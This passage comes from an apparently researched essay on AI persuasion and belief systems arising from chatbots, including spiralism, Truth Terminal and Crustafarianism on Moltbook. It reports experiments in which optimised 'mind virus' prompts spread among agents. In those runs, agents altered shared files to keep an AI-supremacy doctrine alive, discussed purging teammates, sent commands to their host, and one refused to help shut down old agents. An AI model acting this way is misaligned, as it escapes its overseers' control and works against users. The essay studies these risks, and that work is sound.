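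Lyu and colleagues measured both leanings with 20 dilemmas about harmful acts. In ten of them the act does more good than harm, so the theories conflict. In the other ten it does too little good to be worth the harm, so both theories reject it. The method, called process dissociation, assumes that a person judges by consequences with probability *U*, and otherwise rejects harm on principle with probability *D*. This gives

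*share rejected when the act does too little good = U + (1 − U) × D*

*share rejected when the act does more good than harm = (1 − U) × D*

The utilitarian leaning, *U*, is the share of acts a person rejects among those that do too little good, minus the share they reject among those that do more good than harm. The deontological leaning, *D*, is the second share divided by 1 − *U*. Someone who rejects nine of the ten acts of the first kind and six of the ten of the second has a *U* of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and a *D* of 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.86. Scoring the leanings separately allows for people who care about both rules and consequences, or about neither.

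In the first study, 124 people answered the dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with either the deontological or the utilitarian chatbot before answering again. Two weeks after that, they answered alone once more. The table shows how far apart the two groups were, with each group leaning towards its own chatbot's theory after the conversations:

| Leaning | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
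|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | 0.02 SD | 0.90 SD | 0.53 SD |
| Utilitarian | 0.09 SD | 0.98 SD | 0.73 SD |

These differences are large, and more than half of each remained after two weeks. Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalised the principles. But the participants answered the same 20 dilemmas every time, including after they had discussed each one with a chatbot, so some may have remembered their answers without adopting any principle. New dilemmas in the final round would have been a better test. The sample was also small, and 34 of the 160 people who started did not finish.

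In the second study, 274 Americans finished their conversations and then rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not discussed, including legal abortion, compulsory vaccination, a ban on most private gun ownership and the torture of terrorists. The deontological chatbot strengthened people's deontological leaning, which was associated with lower support for ten of the policies and less willingness to vote for each of the 11. The largest effect, on support for abortion rights, was about half a point on a seven-point scale. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who think in terms of rules are reluctant to approve any change that might be wrong. The utilitarian chatbot had no detectable effect of this kind on any policy, perhaps because people who agree that consequences matter can still disagree about what those consequences will be.

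The policy results are weaker evidence than the shifts in moral leaning. They are indirect effects, meaning the part of a difference in policy views that a statistical model attributes to the change in leaning. People were randomly assigned to a chatbot, but how strongly they leaned towards deontology afterwards was not randomly assigned. Religious people, for instance, may lean more towards deontology and also oppose legal abortion for other reasons, which would make the effect of moral leaning on abortion views look larger than it is.

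A smaller experiment also found lasting changes. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated immoral acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for leniency where a rating was high and for strictness where it was low. Ratings moved in the intended direction and had not moved back two weeks later. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled out the usual drift of extreme ratings towards the middle as the explanation. People's views on how severely to punish the acts changed little and inconsistently, so even closely related moral judgments did not reliably move together.

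### From a changed answer to conversion

In the contest with debaters, 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI system. Few of them were converts like the ones Lofland and Stark studied, since conversion lasts and also involves a person's identity, sacrifices and group ties.

Experiments on AI persuasion mostly test opinions on single issues and have paid little attention to identity. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, counts changing someone's identity and discovering new ideologies or religions as forms of persuasion. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) comes closer to testing identity because it measured how people felt about their own party and the opposing one after conversations with AI, although feeling warmer towards the other party would be a much smaller change than joining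 it. Most of the effects did not last, including the effect on the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties.

Researchers have measured participants' actions, but have asked for no more than a signature on a petition, a few minutes' effort or part of a small bonus. A chatbot might lead people to make sacrifices like those of Lofland and Stark's total converts through many steps, each slightly more demanding than the last, but no experiment has tested this, and it would be hard to test ethically.

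There is better evidence on how long the effects last. In the longest follow-up, at five to ten months, about a seventh of the original effect remained. But the conversations had lasted a median of 14 minutes, whereas a believer may return to a doctrine every day for years. Velez and colleagues ran their experiment for eight weeks, but used brief mentions instead of sustained argument. They also cancelled a planned second survey because the stealth effect was so small, so nobody knows how long their overt effect lasted.

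None of these experiments measured group ties, such as whether participants joined an organisation, made friends with people who shared their new view or fell out with people who did not. In the charity experiment, people rated AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. This suggests that a chatbot could supply some of the warmth that drew converts to Miss Lee, though it would not introduce people to other believers.

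A growing movement also needs converts who recruit others, and one study hints that people can move towards a belief without being ready to spread it. Costello and colleagues asked participants to write mock social media posts after their conversations. Arguments against a conspiracy theory had a large effect on the posts, but arguments for it had little effect, even though they had raised belief in it.

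## Have belief systems already come out of chatbot conversations?

In spring 2025, people on Reddit and other sites began publishing long mystical texts that their chatbots had written, and many urged others to produce more. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, the AI researcher Adele Lopez (2025) called the ideas in these texts spiralism. She searched hundreds of accounts, possibly thousands, by hand to rule out sabotage by an AI assistant. She had set out to study users who lost touch with reality, but concluded that psychosis was the exception among the people she found.

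### From an "awakened" chatbot to manifestos

In a typical case, someone who had been talking a lot to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, announced that its persona (the character it played in the conversation) had "awakened". Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a surge at the start of April. GPT-4o had been available since May 2024, so its release alone can't explain the timing. She mainly suspects an update of 27 March. Users also credited a feature that let ChatGPT remember past chats, but OpenAI announced it only on 10 April, after the surge had begun.

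The personas wrote constantly about "the Spiral", a symbol of AI unity, self-awareness and growth. They called their self-awareness a flame and often called the user "Flamebearer". They also demanded rights for AI, and a few drafted plans, which Lopez found very silly, for a successor to today's civilisation.

Lopez describes a common sequence, although the order and timing varied. The user introduced the persona on Reddit and included a manifesto it had written. Users called the pairing of user and persona a "dyad", and the relationship often became romantic. The pair then started a project. Many wrote "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots, or "spores", records of one persona that let a user revive it or move it to another model. Others founded online groups, campaigned for AI rights or published treatises, often hoping future models would learn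 from them. By July 2025, some accounts posted almost nothing their owners had written, and users were passing messages between two chatbots. According to CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, about 30% of cases led to a project, a high rate for something that takes so much effort.

The people most likely to be drawn in used psychedelics or a lot of cannabis, had a mental illness, a brain injury or a neurodivergent condition, or were interested in mysticism. Those interested in mysticism resemble the religious seekers John Lofland and Rodney Stark studied. But Lopez also came across successful developers and people who had once sneered at AI enthusiasts.

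### How many people, and how much of a doctrine?

Lopez had recorded 115 cases on Reddit when she published her findings, and she guessed that the total was somewhere between 2,000 and the tens of thousands. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026), which draws on a report in The Verge, gives her later estimate of about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025. That would be roughly one in 19,000 of ChatGPT's daily users, whom she numbered at 190 million. The estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. Nobody took a random sample of users, and the estimate leaves out people who kept their personas private.

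A hand search can also make a movement look more uniform than it is. Lopez treated certain alchemical symbols as a good sign of a Spiral persona, and cases found by their symbols will share those symbols. She was unsure whether the personas had one coherent ideology or only similar themes. Gizmodo, summarising a Rolling Stone article, reports that the shared terms have no consistent meaning and mainly add atmosphere. Some personas opposed spiralism, apparently because their users did.

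The themes seem to have come largely from the models. Some users were upset to find that strangers had published what they thought were their own discoveries, which suggests that similar ideas had arisen separately. Lopez induced similar behaviour in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose training data ended in August 2024, before spiralism took off. TechRepublic describes research by Anthropic in which emotional disclosures and philosophical questions about a model's identity made open models drift from their usual assistant persona. Coding and writing tasks had much less effect.

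Humans also contributed to Spiralism. About half of the seed prompts that Lopez tried worked on a later model, and at least one prompt in circulation seems to derive from a human author who writes about spirals and sacred geometry. The models had also learned from a great deal of human mystical writing. Spiralism therefore seems to recombine New Age spirituality, science fiction and arguments for AI rights, with little sign of a new basic value.

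Its public reach was small. *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary that also draws on The Verge, notes that many of the accounts got little or no engagement. Posting a manifesto takes a few seconds once a chatbot has written it, so the number of posts is a poor measure of the number of readers.

### Parasites or misguided altruists?

Lopez compared the harmful personas to parasites because they fed users' false beliefs and led users to create more personas. In *Persona Parasitology*, Douglas (2026) asked what this comparison would predict if taken seriously. On this account, the persona is only a symptom of a pattern of information that reproduces and can exist in both models and people. A persona could therefore be sincerely kind, as far as that applies to a model, and still belong to a pattern that harms people as it spreads.

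Biologists expect a parasite's harmfulness to depend on how it spreads, because a parasite that disables its host too early cannot reach the next one. Douglas applies this to four routes:

| How the pattern spreads | What it needs from the user | How harmful it can become |
|---|---|---|
| Long relationship with one user | Regular conversations for weeks or months | Less harmful, perhaps even beneficial |
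| Recruitment online | Enough health to keep posting | More harmful, though visibly unwell recruiters may put people off |
| Training data for future models | One upload | Very harmful |
| Messages between AI systems | Nothing, once people are no longer involved | No limit from the need to keep users functioning |

Douglas predicted that distinct strains would develop for different routes of transmission, and that finding little variation in late 2026 would be evidence against strong selection. Features that help the pattern spread, such as demands for AI rights, should last longer than decorative ones such as spirals. If companies suppressed the personas, subtler ones should appear within months. Cases of harm should increasingly be either very mild or very severe.

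The evidence so far does little to support the first prediction. TechRepublic reported that posts fell sharply after OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, and its description of spiralism that August had much the same themes as Lopez's a year earlier. But Douglas also warned that strains could die out when companies withdraw models, and would take longer to diverge if few people were affected, so the absence of distinct strains is only weak evidence against the theory.

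A commenter on Lopez's post proposed a simpler explanation, that users believed a sentient being was trapped and needed help, and published its strange messages out of misguided altruism. The commenter compared Lopez's approach to describing Christianity as a text that infects people and makes them build large halls, without mentioning that Christians believe it. Lopez replied that many users also enjoyed the importance their chatbots had given them, and that a parasite can be harmful even if its host means well.

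These explanations are compatible. People may pass messages on out of altruism, and selection may explain why appeals for help outnumber other messages. But the parasite comparison gives too little weight to the users' beliefs. Lopez observed that people most often broke free when a chatbot told them too blatant a lie, which makes sense if they had been acting on what it told them because they trusted it.

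### Truth Terminal and a religion with a token

Spiralism had no single human founder, but an earlier case had identifiable people behind it. In 2024 Andy Ayrey, a New Zealand developer, let two copies of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus talk to each other unsupervised. Their output included a mock gospel based on an obscene internet image. Ayrey wrote about it with Claude's help, and later trained an open model on this and other material to create Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own account on the social network X. There it preached the joke religion and asked for money. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin.

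In October 2024 an anonymous person created a crypto token called Goatseus Maximus, after the religion, and Truth Terminal endorsed it. Within weeks the token's total market value passed $1 billion, though it later lost most of that value. Models generated most of the text, Ayrey chose the training material and supervised the account, and traders provided the publicity and the money.

New religions usually struggle to raise money, but this one attracted it almost at once. Buyers of its token needed to believe only that somebody else would pay more for it, however, so we can't infer the number of believers from its price. A group described in Religion Watch's *Self-generated spirituality by AI?* (2025) seems to have been more sincere. Its members claimed to have discovered "quasi-autonomous mythological entities" inside language models, and the group had devotees as well as a token.

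### How often chatbots distort beliefs and values

Public cases cannot show how often chatbots mislead people in private. In *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud used an automated, privacy-preserving method to examine about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's picture of reality, replace the user's own value judgements, or lead the user to act against their values. Severe potential was rare:

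| What the conversation could distort | Frequency of severe potential | Per million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | 770 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | 480 |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 170 |

Milder forms were much more common, at roughly one conversation in 50 to 70. In the severe cases, Claude confirmed stories of persecution or told users they had a grand identity, and it passed firm moral judgement on people it knew only from the user's account. Users tended to rate conversations with the potential for these problems more favourably than others, so training a model only on ratings might make the problems worse.

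These figures measure potential harm, as judged by an AI classifier, and the researchers could not track what users later believed. The figures also concern individual judgements, such as whether a partner is manipulative. If a chatbot misleads thousands of people in different directions, they do not share an ideology. Spiralism was unusual because so many conversations went in the same direction.

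OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or 700 in every million, show possible signs of mania or psychosis, as reported by Michigan Public (2026). The estimate counts symptoms whatever their cause and does not measure belief in the Spiral.

Brinsa describes two Stanford studies of how false beliefs build up in long conversations. One examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them, and found that romantic language and claims of sentience appeared more often in longer conversations. The other modelled how beliefs passed between people and chatbots. People introduced delusions in short bursts, and chatbots sustained them for much longer, mostly by staying consistent with their own earlier messages. That may be why a persona can seem to have firm convictions. The 19 people all reported harm, so their conversations can't be used to infer what happens in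 ordinary use.

### Charisma without a church

Max Weber defined charismatic authority by how followers see a leader, so a chatbot can have such authority over a user even if it has no conviction or consciousness. The religion scholar Morgan Shipley similarly argues in *Why AI resembles a charismatic religious leader* that AI can act as a charismatic figure without standing on a stage, founding a church or gathering disciples. In *The Guru in Your Pocket*, Shipley (2026) also cites a Pew survey in which about one in ten American adults, and one in five of those under 30, reported using chatbots for emotional support or advice. People used to turn largely to religious communities, therapists and spiritual advisers for help making sense of grief and suffering.

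Chatbots resemble founders less in the demands they make. Founders such as Hong Xiuquan gave orders that their followers had not expected and often did not like. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, and some personas rejected spiralism when their users did, which suggests that much of their authority came from the user. Obedience was also rare in the Claude study, where about one conversation in 3,900 included a severe case of a user treating the model as an authority over them.

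Spiralism also lacked most of the social structure of a new religious movement. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua reports that researchers prefer to call it "quasi-religious" because it had no leader or rigid hierarchy and its rules were vague. Anyone could join by awakening a chatbot, and each user then formed a small community around it. Experts on cults cited in Mindplex's *AI chatbots spark shared mystical beliefs online* also noted the lack of pressure to join, but compared the chatbot to a cult leader with one follower. A chatbot can give that follower unlimited attention, which a human founder with thousands of followers cannot. But the follower meets no fellow believers through the chatbot, and fellow believers kept Miss Lee's converts committed.

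Some believers treat the chatbot as a tool rather than as the leader. Keen (2026), in *An AI Communion of Saints*, interviewed the journalist Sam Kestenbaum about Americans who say they reach spirits through ChatGPT. Most of them do not think the machine is alive. They regard it as a faster Ouija board, and one man says he had heard from his spirit for years before ChatGPT existed. These people use the chatbot within an older belief system. *Prophet bots* (Hyde, 2026) describes the other extreme, Crustafarianism, a religion that AI agents seem to have created on their own social network.

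### Which steps did spiralism complete?

Spiralism went furthest in the early steps from a small circle to a mass movement:

| Step | How far spiralism got |
|---|---|
| Formulating the doctrine | Partly: recurring themes and many manifestos, but no agreed creed |
| Winning the first converts | Yes: probably thousands, mostly through private conversations |
| Turning belief into commitment | For some: about 30% of cases led to a project |
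| Spreading to new circles | Partly: many websites and several companies' models, but often few readers |
| Setting off a cascade | No sign of one |
| Overturning a convention | No |
| Outliving the founder | Partly: activity continued after GPT-4o, at a much lower level |

If Lopez's estimate is right, spiralism reached about 10,000 cases within a year. By Stark's calculation, Christianity took more than 60 years to reach that number. Christianity grew as converts won more converts, but most spiralists seem to have found the doctrine through the same product. The number of cases jumped when the product changed, and the posts declined after OpenAI withdrew it. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users can thus produce a large first generation of believers even if none of them recruits anyone else.

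The one clear collective success had a much narrower aim, which was to bring back GPT-4o after OpenAI first retired it in August 2025. Users protested and got it back within days. Some grieved for it as they would for a friend or lover, but people could join the protest simply because they liked the model, without believing in the Spiral.

The final retirement in 2026 was a harder test, similar to the death of a founder. Users could use spores to find a successor in another model, much as Tibetans use prescribed signs to find a new Dalai Lama. According to TechRepublic, about half of the accounts Lopez originally recorded were still active and devoted to the subject. The share is probably lower among all users who had once awakened a chatbot, because those accounts belonged to people committed enough to post in public.

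## Can ideologies spread among AI agents?

Spiralism depended on people to carry its texts from one chatbot to another, but AI agents can message each other directly. Companies already run teams of agents on shared software projects, and agents have had their own social network since January 2026. If agents can convert each other, and the converts recruit others, a doctrine's following could compound as Christianity's did, but with seconds between conversations instead of days.

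### Naming games and a preached religion

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 agents play a game much like the one in which Centola and colleagues found a tipping point among people. In each round, two randomly paired agents picked a name from a list of ten letters. They gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent saw only its last five games and was not told about a wider group. Even so, every group settled on one name, with all four models tested. Groups of 200 also settled on one name.

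The agents settled on some names much more often than others, even in a version with only two names, where they had shown no preference in the first round. The preference came from how they reacted to particular sequences of matches and mismatches, so testing one agent alone would not have revealed it.

Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used a different name. The minority needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% of the group with one model to 67% with another, whereas among people the tipping point lay between 21% and 25%. Groups running a third model dropped the less favoured name without any such minority. How well a new convention suits the model can therefore matter more than how many agents promote it. But these agents were choosing between letters, which is simpler than adopting a doctrine, and every agent in a group ran the same model, while real networks mix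 models.

*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents adopt claims in the pattern expected of complex contagion, and that beliefs spread further in clustered networks. Removing an established belief was harder than preventing it from taking hold. How readily an agent adopted a claim depended on how plausible the claim was, how reliable its source seemed and what the agent already believed.

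*Project Sid* (2024), an early simulation, put 500 agents in a virtual world with several towns and made 20 of them priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion. The priests started in one village with a strong motivation to convert others, and the religion spread. This shows that agents can pass on a doctrine when somebody assigns missionaries to it. It is only weak evidence about whether agents would start one, since people wrote both the religion and the priests' motivation.

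### Missionaries in a team of programmers

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested several doctrines on several models. They use the term "mind virus" for an idea or goal that leads the agents that adopt it to pass it on. In one setting, six agents shared a software project. Five had ordinary programming tasks. The sixth had a system prompt containing a doctrine and the aim of spreading it, and could only send private messages.

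The researchers considered two of their four ideologies benign. One was strong concern for whales, and the other was the view that AI systems may deserve moral protection. The two harmful ideologies were the supremacy of AI over humans and the global dominance of one country, with versions for China, the United States and Germany. To find wording that spread, the researchers had another LLM revise the missionary's instructions over several rounds and kept the versions that won over the most agents. The results therefore show how well a deliberately optimised doctrine can spread, but not how often a contagious one would arise by chance.

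Each programming agent had a private memory file. At the end, a message warned the agent that it was about to lose the conversation so far and gave it one last turn to save what was important. A separate LLM then scored the file from 0 to 3, and only a 3, for a file that clearly advocated the doctrine, counted as adoption. Papadopoulos and colleagues chose this measure because the file serves partly as a hidden scratchpad, so it is more likely to reveal the agent's real aims. They also tried judging the whole conversation and questioning agents afterwards, but both methods were noisy.

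The benign doctrines generally spread further than the harmful ones. The doctrine of AI supremacy took hold among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

Adopting a doctrine sometimes changed what the agents did. In one run, Claude Haiku agents that had adopted the whale doctrine planned a project to translate whale calls and wrote specifications for it. In another, Gemini agents dropped their programming tasks and altered shared files so that the doctrine of AI supremacy would persist. Agents with harmful doctrines often discussed converting or "purging" teammates who had not joined. The most serious actions were rare, and agents sent commands to the cloud service that hosted them in only one of 20 runs.

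Adoption fell sharply when the missionary could write to only one teammate, who could write to all the others. That teammate often took up the doctrine but failed to pass it on, like the verbal converts in John Lofland and Rodney Stark's study. So one persistent missionary produced most of the adoption in the fully connected team.

### What survives a memory wipe

The other setting tested whether new adherents could recruit others. Agents met in pairs, exchanged messages for ten turns each, and then lost all memory of the conversation, keeping only their files. One of these files, modelled on one in the popular agent program OpenClaw, describes the agent's character and goals, and the program inserts it into the system prompt every time the agent starts.

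If each adherent meets *k* new agents, and each meeting passes on the idea with probability *p*, then

*new adherents per existing adherent = k × p*

and the idea spreads exponentially when this is above 1. Papadopoulos and colleagues measured *p* most closely for contagious instructions to carry out an action, such as creating a file that advertises a cryptocurrency. Agents that had saved the instructions in their character file passed them on in 55% of meetings, so meeting two new agents each would be enough for growth. Agents that had saved them elsewhere succeeded in only 17% of meetings and would need to meet six. They usually failed because they overlooked or ignored the file when they started again.

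Ideologies were harder to preserve because agents retold them in their own words. A doctrine of American dominance turned into a remark that agents depend on a certain kind of hardware and software. A doctrine of AI rights shrank to the idea that each agent should treat the next one as real. The altered versions could still spread as well as the originals. The content changed less when agents copied a text exactly, which is also a reason for human religions to have scripture.

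The researchers also tested whether agents would apply a doctrine to new questions rather than just repeat it. They posed questions a user might ask, including a request for tips on shutting down some outdated AI agents and moving to a newer model. An agent that had taken up the AI welfare doctrine declined to help and cited the commitments in its files.

But the model itself never changed. If someone deletes the file, the agent loses the doctrine at once, even if it argued firmly for it the day before. Copying the file can create another adherent just as quickly. In this respect, an agent's adopting a doctrine is more like taking a job with written duties than like religious conversion, which usually leaves traces in a person's memory and friendships even after they stop believing.

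### Which agents resisted

Resistance to a harmful doctrine did not guarantee resistance to contagious instructions:

| Model | AI welfare, in the team | AI supremacy, in the team | Instructions to act, in the chain of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Spread | Spread | Spread |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Spread | Did not spread | Spread |
| GPT-5.4 | Spread | Did not spread | Spread about as well as with Haiku |
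| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Spread | Did not spread | Did not spread |

More capable models tended to resist the texts better, but GPT-5.4 was an exception. The comparison is also uneven because the researchers optimised the texts on Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Other models might be susceptible to texts optimised for them, although the researchers tried this with Sonnet and failed. All four researchers had ties to Anthropic, which makes Claude, so an independent replication would be useful.

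Agents with no task and no defined character were the easiest to win over. Those with work to do often focused on it and failed to pass the instructions on. Agents were also warier when they believed they were on a social network.

A short warning in the system prompt about self-propagating ideas was the most effective protection. It stopped contagious instructions completely, and some warned agents even persuaded the agent carrying them to delete them. The researchers then tried more than 150 texts designed to get past the warning in Claude Haiku 4.5, and none spread beyond a single meeting. But all of these texts included instructions to pass them on, which is what the warning described. An idea that agents repeat only because they find it interesting might be harder to recognise.

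### The "viral persona"

Many of the texts shared a style unrelated to their subject. Whether they promoted whales or German dominance, they mentioned resonance, echoes, nodes and the survival of memory, often in the tone of science fiction. Papadopoulos and colleagues call this the "viral persona" and note that it resembles the personas of spiralism.

The style comes mainly from what models associate with spreading an idea, rather than from selection for texts that spread. When the researchers had the same LLM write new texts without any selection, consciousness or persistence was a theme in 96% of them, compared with 99% of the successful texts. Resonance was a theme in 29% of the unselected texts and 22% of the successful ones. Most other models they tried produced similar themes.

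This style still seems to help texts spread. Texts stripped of these themes usually spread less well, especially harmful ones, although a few plain texts did well. The parasite comparison suggests that competition among personas shaped spiralism's doctrine, but if models produce this style by default, its presence in spiralism is weak evidence for that.

### Moltbook and the Church of Molt

Moltbook, a discussion site like Reddit, opened in late January 2026. People can read it, but only agents are supposed to post. Most agents there run on OpenClaw, which activates them every few hours to check the site. Within days, Moltbook reported 1.5 million registered agents.

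On 29 January an agent announced the Church of Molt and offered places for prophets. Its religion, Crustafarianism, uses a lobster shedding its shell as a metaphor for an agent losing its context. It teaches believers to discard what is stale and keep what is true. The religion soon had five tenets, 32 verses, several rituals and a website that claimed 1,061 adherents. Hyde observes that it has many rules of good practice but no real moral code.

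The press reported that machines had founded a religion. Elon Musk called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity", the hypothetical point at which machines surpass human intelligence. *MIT Technology Review* called Moltbook "AI theatre".

The religion was tiny compared with its publicity. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) counted 153 posts and 51 subscribers for Crustafarianism in the site's first nine days, about 0.1% of all posts and 0.2% of the 27,269 agents in the data. Subscribing commits an agent to nothing, so even 51 may overstate how many took the religion seriously.

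Agents on Moltbook also formed few of the ties through which people usually convert. Only 4.1% of the pairs that interacted did so in both directions, and 88.8% of comments replied directly to a post instead of continuing a conversation. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that votes and interactions with other agents hardly changed what agents wrote. The site produced no lasting leaders, and the agents had no shared memory of which agents were influential.

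*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) reports that the number of active agents peaked near 124,000 a week and fell more than tenfold over the site's first eight months.

### How much of it was human?

The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents, or 88 each on average. A flaw in the site also let people post under any agent's name.

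Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate human activity from automatic activity by its timing. An agent that acts on its own schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person can prompt it at any moment. Li therefore calculated for each account

*variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap*

An account with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours between posts scores about 0.2, while one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same average gap but scores 1.3. Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign of independent agents and scores above 1 as a sign of human involvement. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and 54.8% scored above 1.

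The account that first posted about Crustafarianism was in the high group, and none of the six widely publicised themes that Li traced began with a clearly independent agent. A security failure closed the site for 44 hours, and owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Afterwards, the share of posts about Crustafarianism fell from 0.51% to 0.18%, which suggests that the topic depended on people's attention.

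However, timing is an imperfect sign of whether a person or an agent is behind the posts. An agent acting on its own can post at irregular intervals, because it decides each time it wakes whether to post. A person can also write a doctrine into an agent's instructions once and have the agent preach it on a regular schedule. The novelty may also have worn off during the shutdown. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Let There Be Claws* that public records alone cannot show how much of Crustafarianism came from people and how much from agents.

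Papadopoulos and colleagues examined whether any doctrine had passed from agent to agent. They searched posts up to mid-March for messages that asked readers to spread them, found about 2,000, and checked whether other accounts had posted the same or similar text. In nearly every case, one person's bots or a handful of accounts had written most of the posts, and the activity ended soon after they stopped. Crustafarianism was the only partial exception. A single agent wrote most of its posts, but others kept posting for a while after that agent slowed down. Its church also offered a program that overwrote an agent's character file with the church's scripture, but fewer than ten other agents posted the installation instructions.

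The researchers concluded that ideologies probably had not spread successfully on Moltbook. Their search started from open appeals, so it could have missed a belief that spread quietly through ordinary conversation. But they also built a small copy of the site for experiments, and the methods that had worked on pairs of agents failed there. Agents distrusted what they read, and unrelated posts diluted the message.

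### From agents to people

Crustafarianism became known because people can read what agents post, and the agents had plenty of human help. According to Li, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, found that several of the most widely shared Moltbook screenshots traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that never existed. Journalists and social media users then brought an audience far larger than the church's own.

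Agents' posts could also end up in the training data of later models, which would carry the doctrine to people who had never heard of Moltbook. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on about 232,000 Moltbook posts. Its score on a test of whether models avoid common falsehoods fell from 36.6% to as low as 18.7%. Training it on the same amount of human writing from Reddit lowered the score to about 21%, so most of the harm came from training on forum posts of any kind. The tests covered truthfulness and general misbehaviour, so they don't show whether the model became any more Crustafarian. Posts about the religion were also so small a share of the data that a model would have had little chance to learn it.

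Advice is the most direct way for agents to spread a doctrine to people. Many OpenClaw agents are personal assistants, so an agent that picks up a doctrine from other agents may later answer its owner's questions. The refusal to help shut down old agents shows how a doctrine could affect those answers. In another test, a user asked for arguments against a friend's belief that China was culturally and technologically superior, but an agent with the doctrine of Chinese dominance argued that the friend was right.

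No real user received this advice, so its effect on people is unknown. The experiments on stealth persuasion suggest that the effect would be small if the agent slipped the doctrine into unrelated conversations, and larger if the owner had asked about the subject. Each agent would usually influence only its owner, so a doctrine would have to spread among many people's agents before it could reach many people this way. Crustafarianism did not manage that, even on a site built for agents to talk to each other.

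## What could go wrong, and how strong are the arguments?

In April 2023, two years before spiralism appeared, the historian Yuval Noah Harari warned in *The Economist* that AI could mass-produce "scriptures for new cults". He thought these might be the first cults whose sacred texts had no human author, according to Econlib's *Harari and the Danger of Artificial Intelligence*. He also told a forum in Switzerland that computers might instruct believers to kill, according to The Jewish Independent's *Yuval Noah Harari warns AI can create religious texts* (2023). People have since revered texts that chatbots wrote, so part of the warning has come true. But nothing in the accounts of spiralism resembles a sect that kills on a machine's orders.

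Warnings like Harari's depend on an argument with four premises:

1. AI makes doctrines cheap to write and to tailor to each listener.
2. Some of these doctrines will win committed followers.
3. Some of the doctrines with committed followers will be seriously harmful.
4. Correction will come too late to prevent the harm.

The premises work together like factors in a product:

*expected disasters = serious attempts × chance of a committed following × share that are harmful × share that nobody corrects in time*

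Suppose there are 1,000 serious attempts to start an ideology, 1 in 100 wins a committed following, 1 in 10 of those is harmful, and 1 in 10 of the harmful ones goes uncorrected. The expected number of disasters is then 0.1, and ten times as many attempts would raise it to 1. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The argument can hold even if most doctrines fail, but not if any factor is close to zero.

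### Cheap to write, harder to share

Writing a doctrine was never the main expense of spreading it, though AI has clearly made the writing cheap. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier made this point in an early 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. He estimated that a propagandist could hire someone to write an opinion piece for a few thousand dollars, but that getting more than a few hundred people to read it on Facebook would cost a lot.

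Tailoring also has a drawback for a movement. Mercier pointed out that people read things partly so they can discuss them with others. An argument that convinces only one person is hard to pass on, so persuasion may stop with that person. If a chatbot wrote a different creed for each user, it would not produce an ideology, because an ideology is shared by a group. A founder can avoid this by keeping the creed the same for everyone and tailoring only the reasons for it, as missionaries have long done.

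### The sceptics' case

Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to persuade than most of us assume. He reasons that if listening to others had usually harmed our ancestors, they would have evolved to stop listening. People can therefore safely be open to information only because they also check it. They ask whether a claim fits what they already know, whether the source is trustworthy and whether the argument is good. Mercier calls this "open vigilance", and he thinks people today more often reject true information than accept false information.

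He also doubts that people hold the strange beliefs they profess in the same way as their ordinary ones. Someone who sees their boss shredding documents will probably be afraid and keep quiet. But people who say the CIA organised the attacks of 11 September 2001 announce it publicly and don't act as if the CIA might kill them for it. Many people who appear to believe a doctrine may be like John Lofland and Rodney Stark's verbal converts, who professed a doctrine but did little for it.

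Getting people's attention is another obstacle. *Don't Panic Yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025) reviews evidence from political campaigns that paid for it. A meta-analysis of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choices in general elections. In another study, about 1.7 million persuadable voters were each shown an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months, with minimal effects.

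Felix Simon and Sacha Altay also argue that demand drives the consumption of misinformation. People with unfavourable views of vaccines are much more likely to visit anti-vaccine websites, and most false and inflammatory content reaches a narrow fringe who look for it. The internet already offers these people more than they can read, so adding more should make little difference unless some demand is unmet.

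Finally, any improvement in AI persuasion is available to everyone, including churches, journalists, governments and rival sects, so Mercier expects much of the advantage to cancel out.

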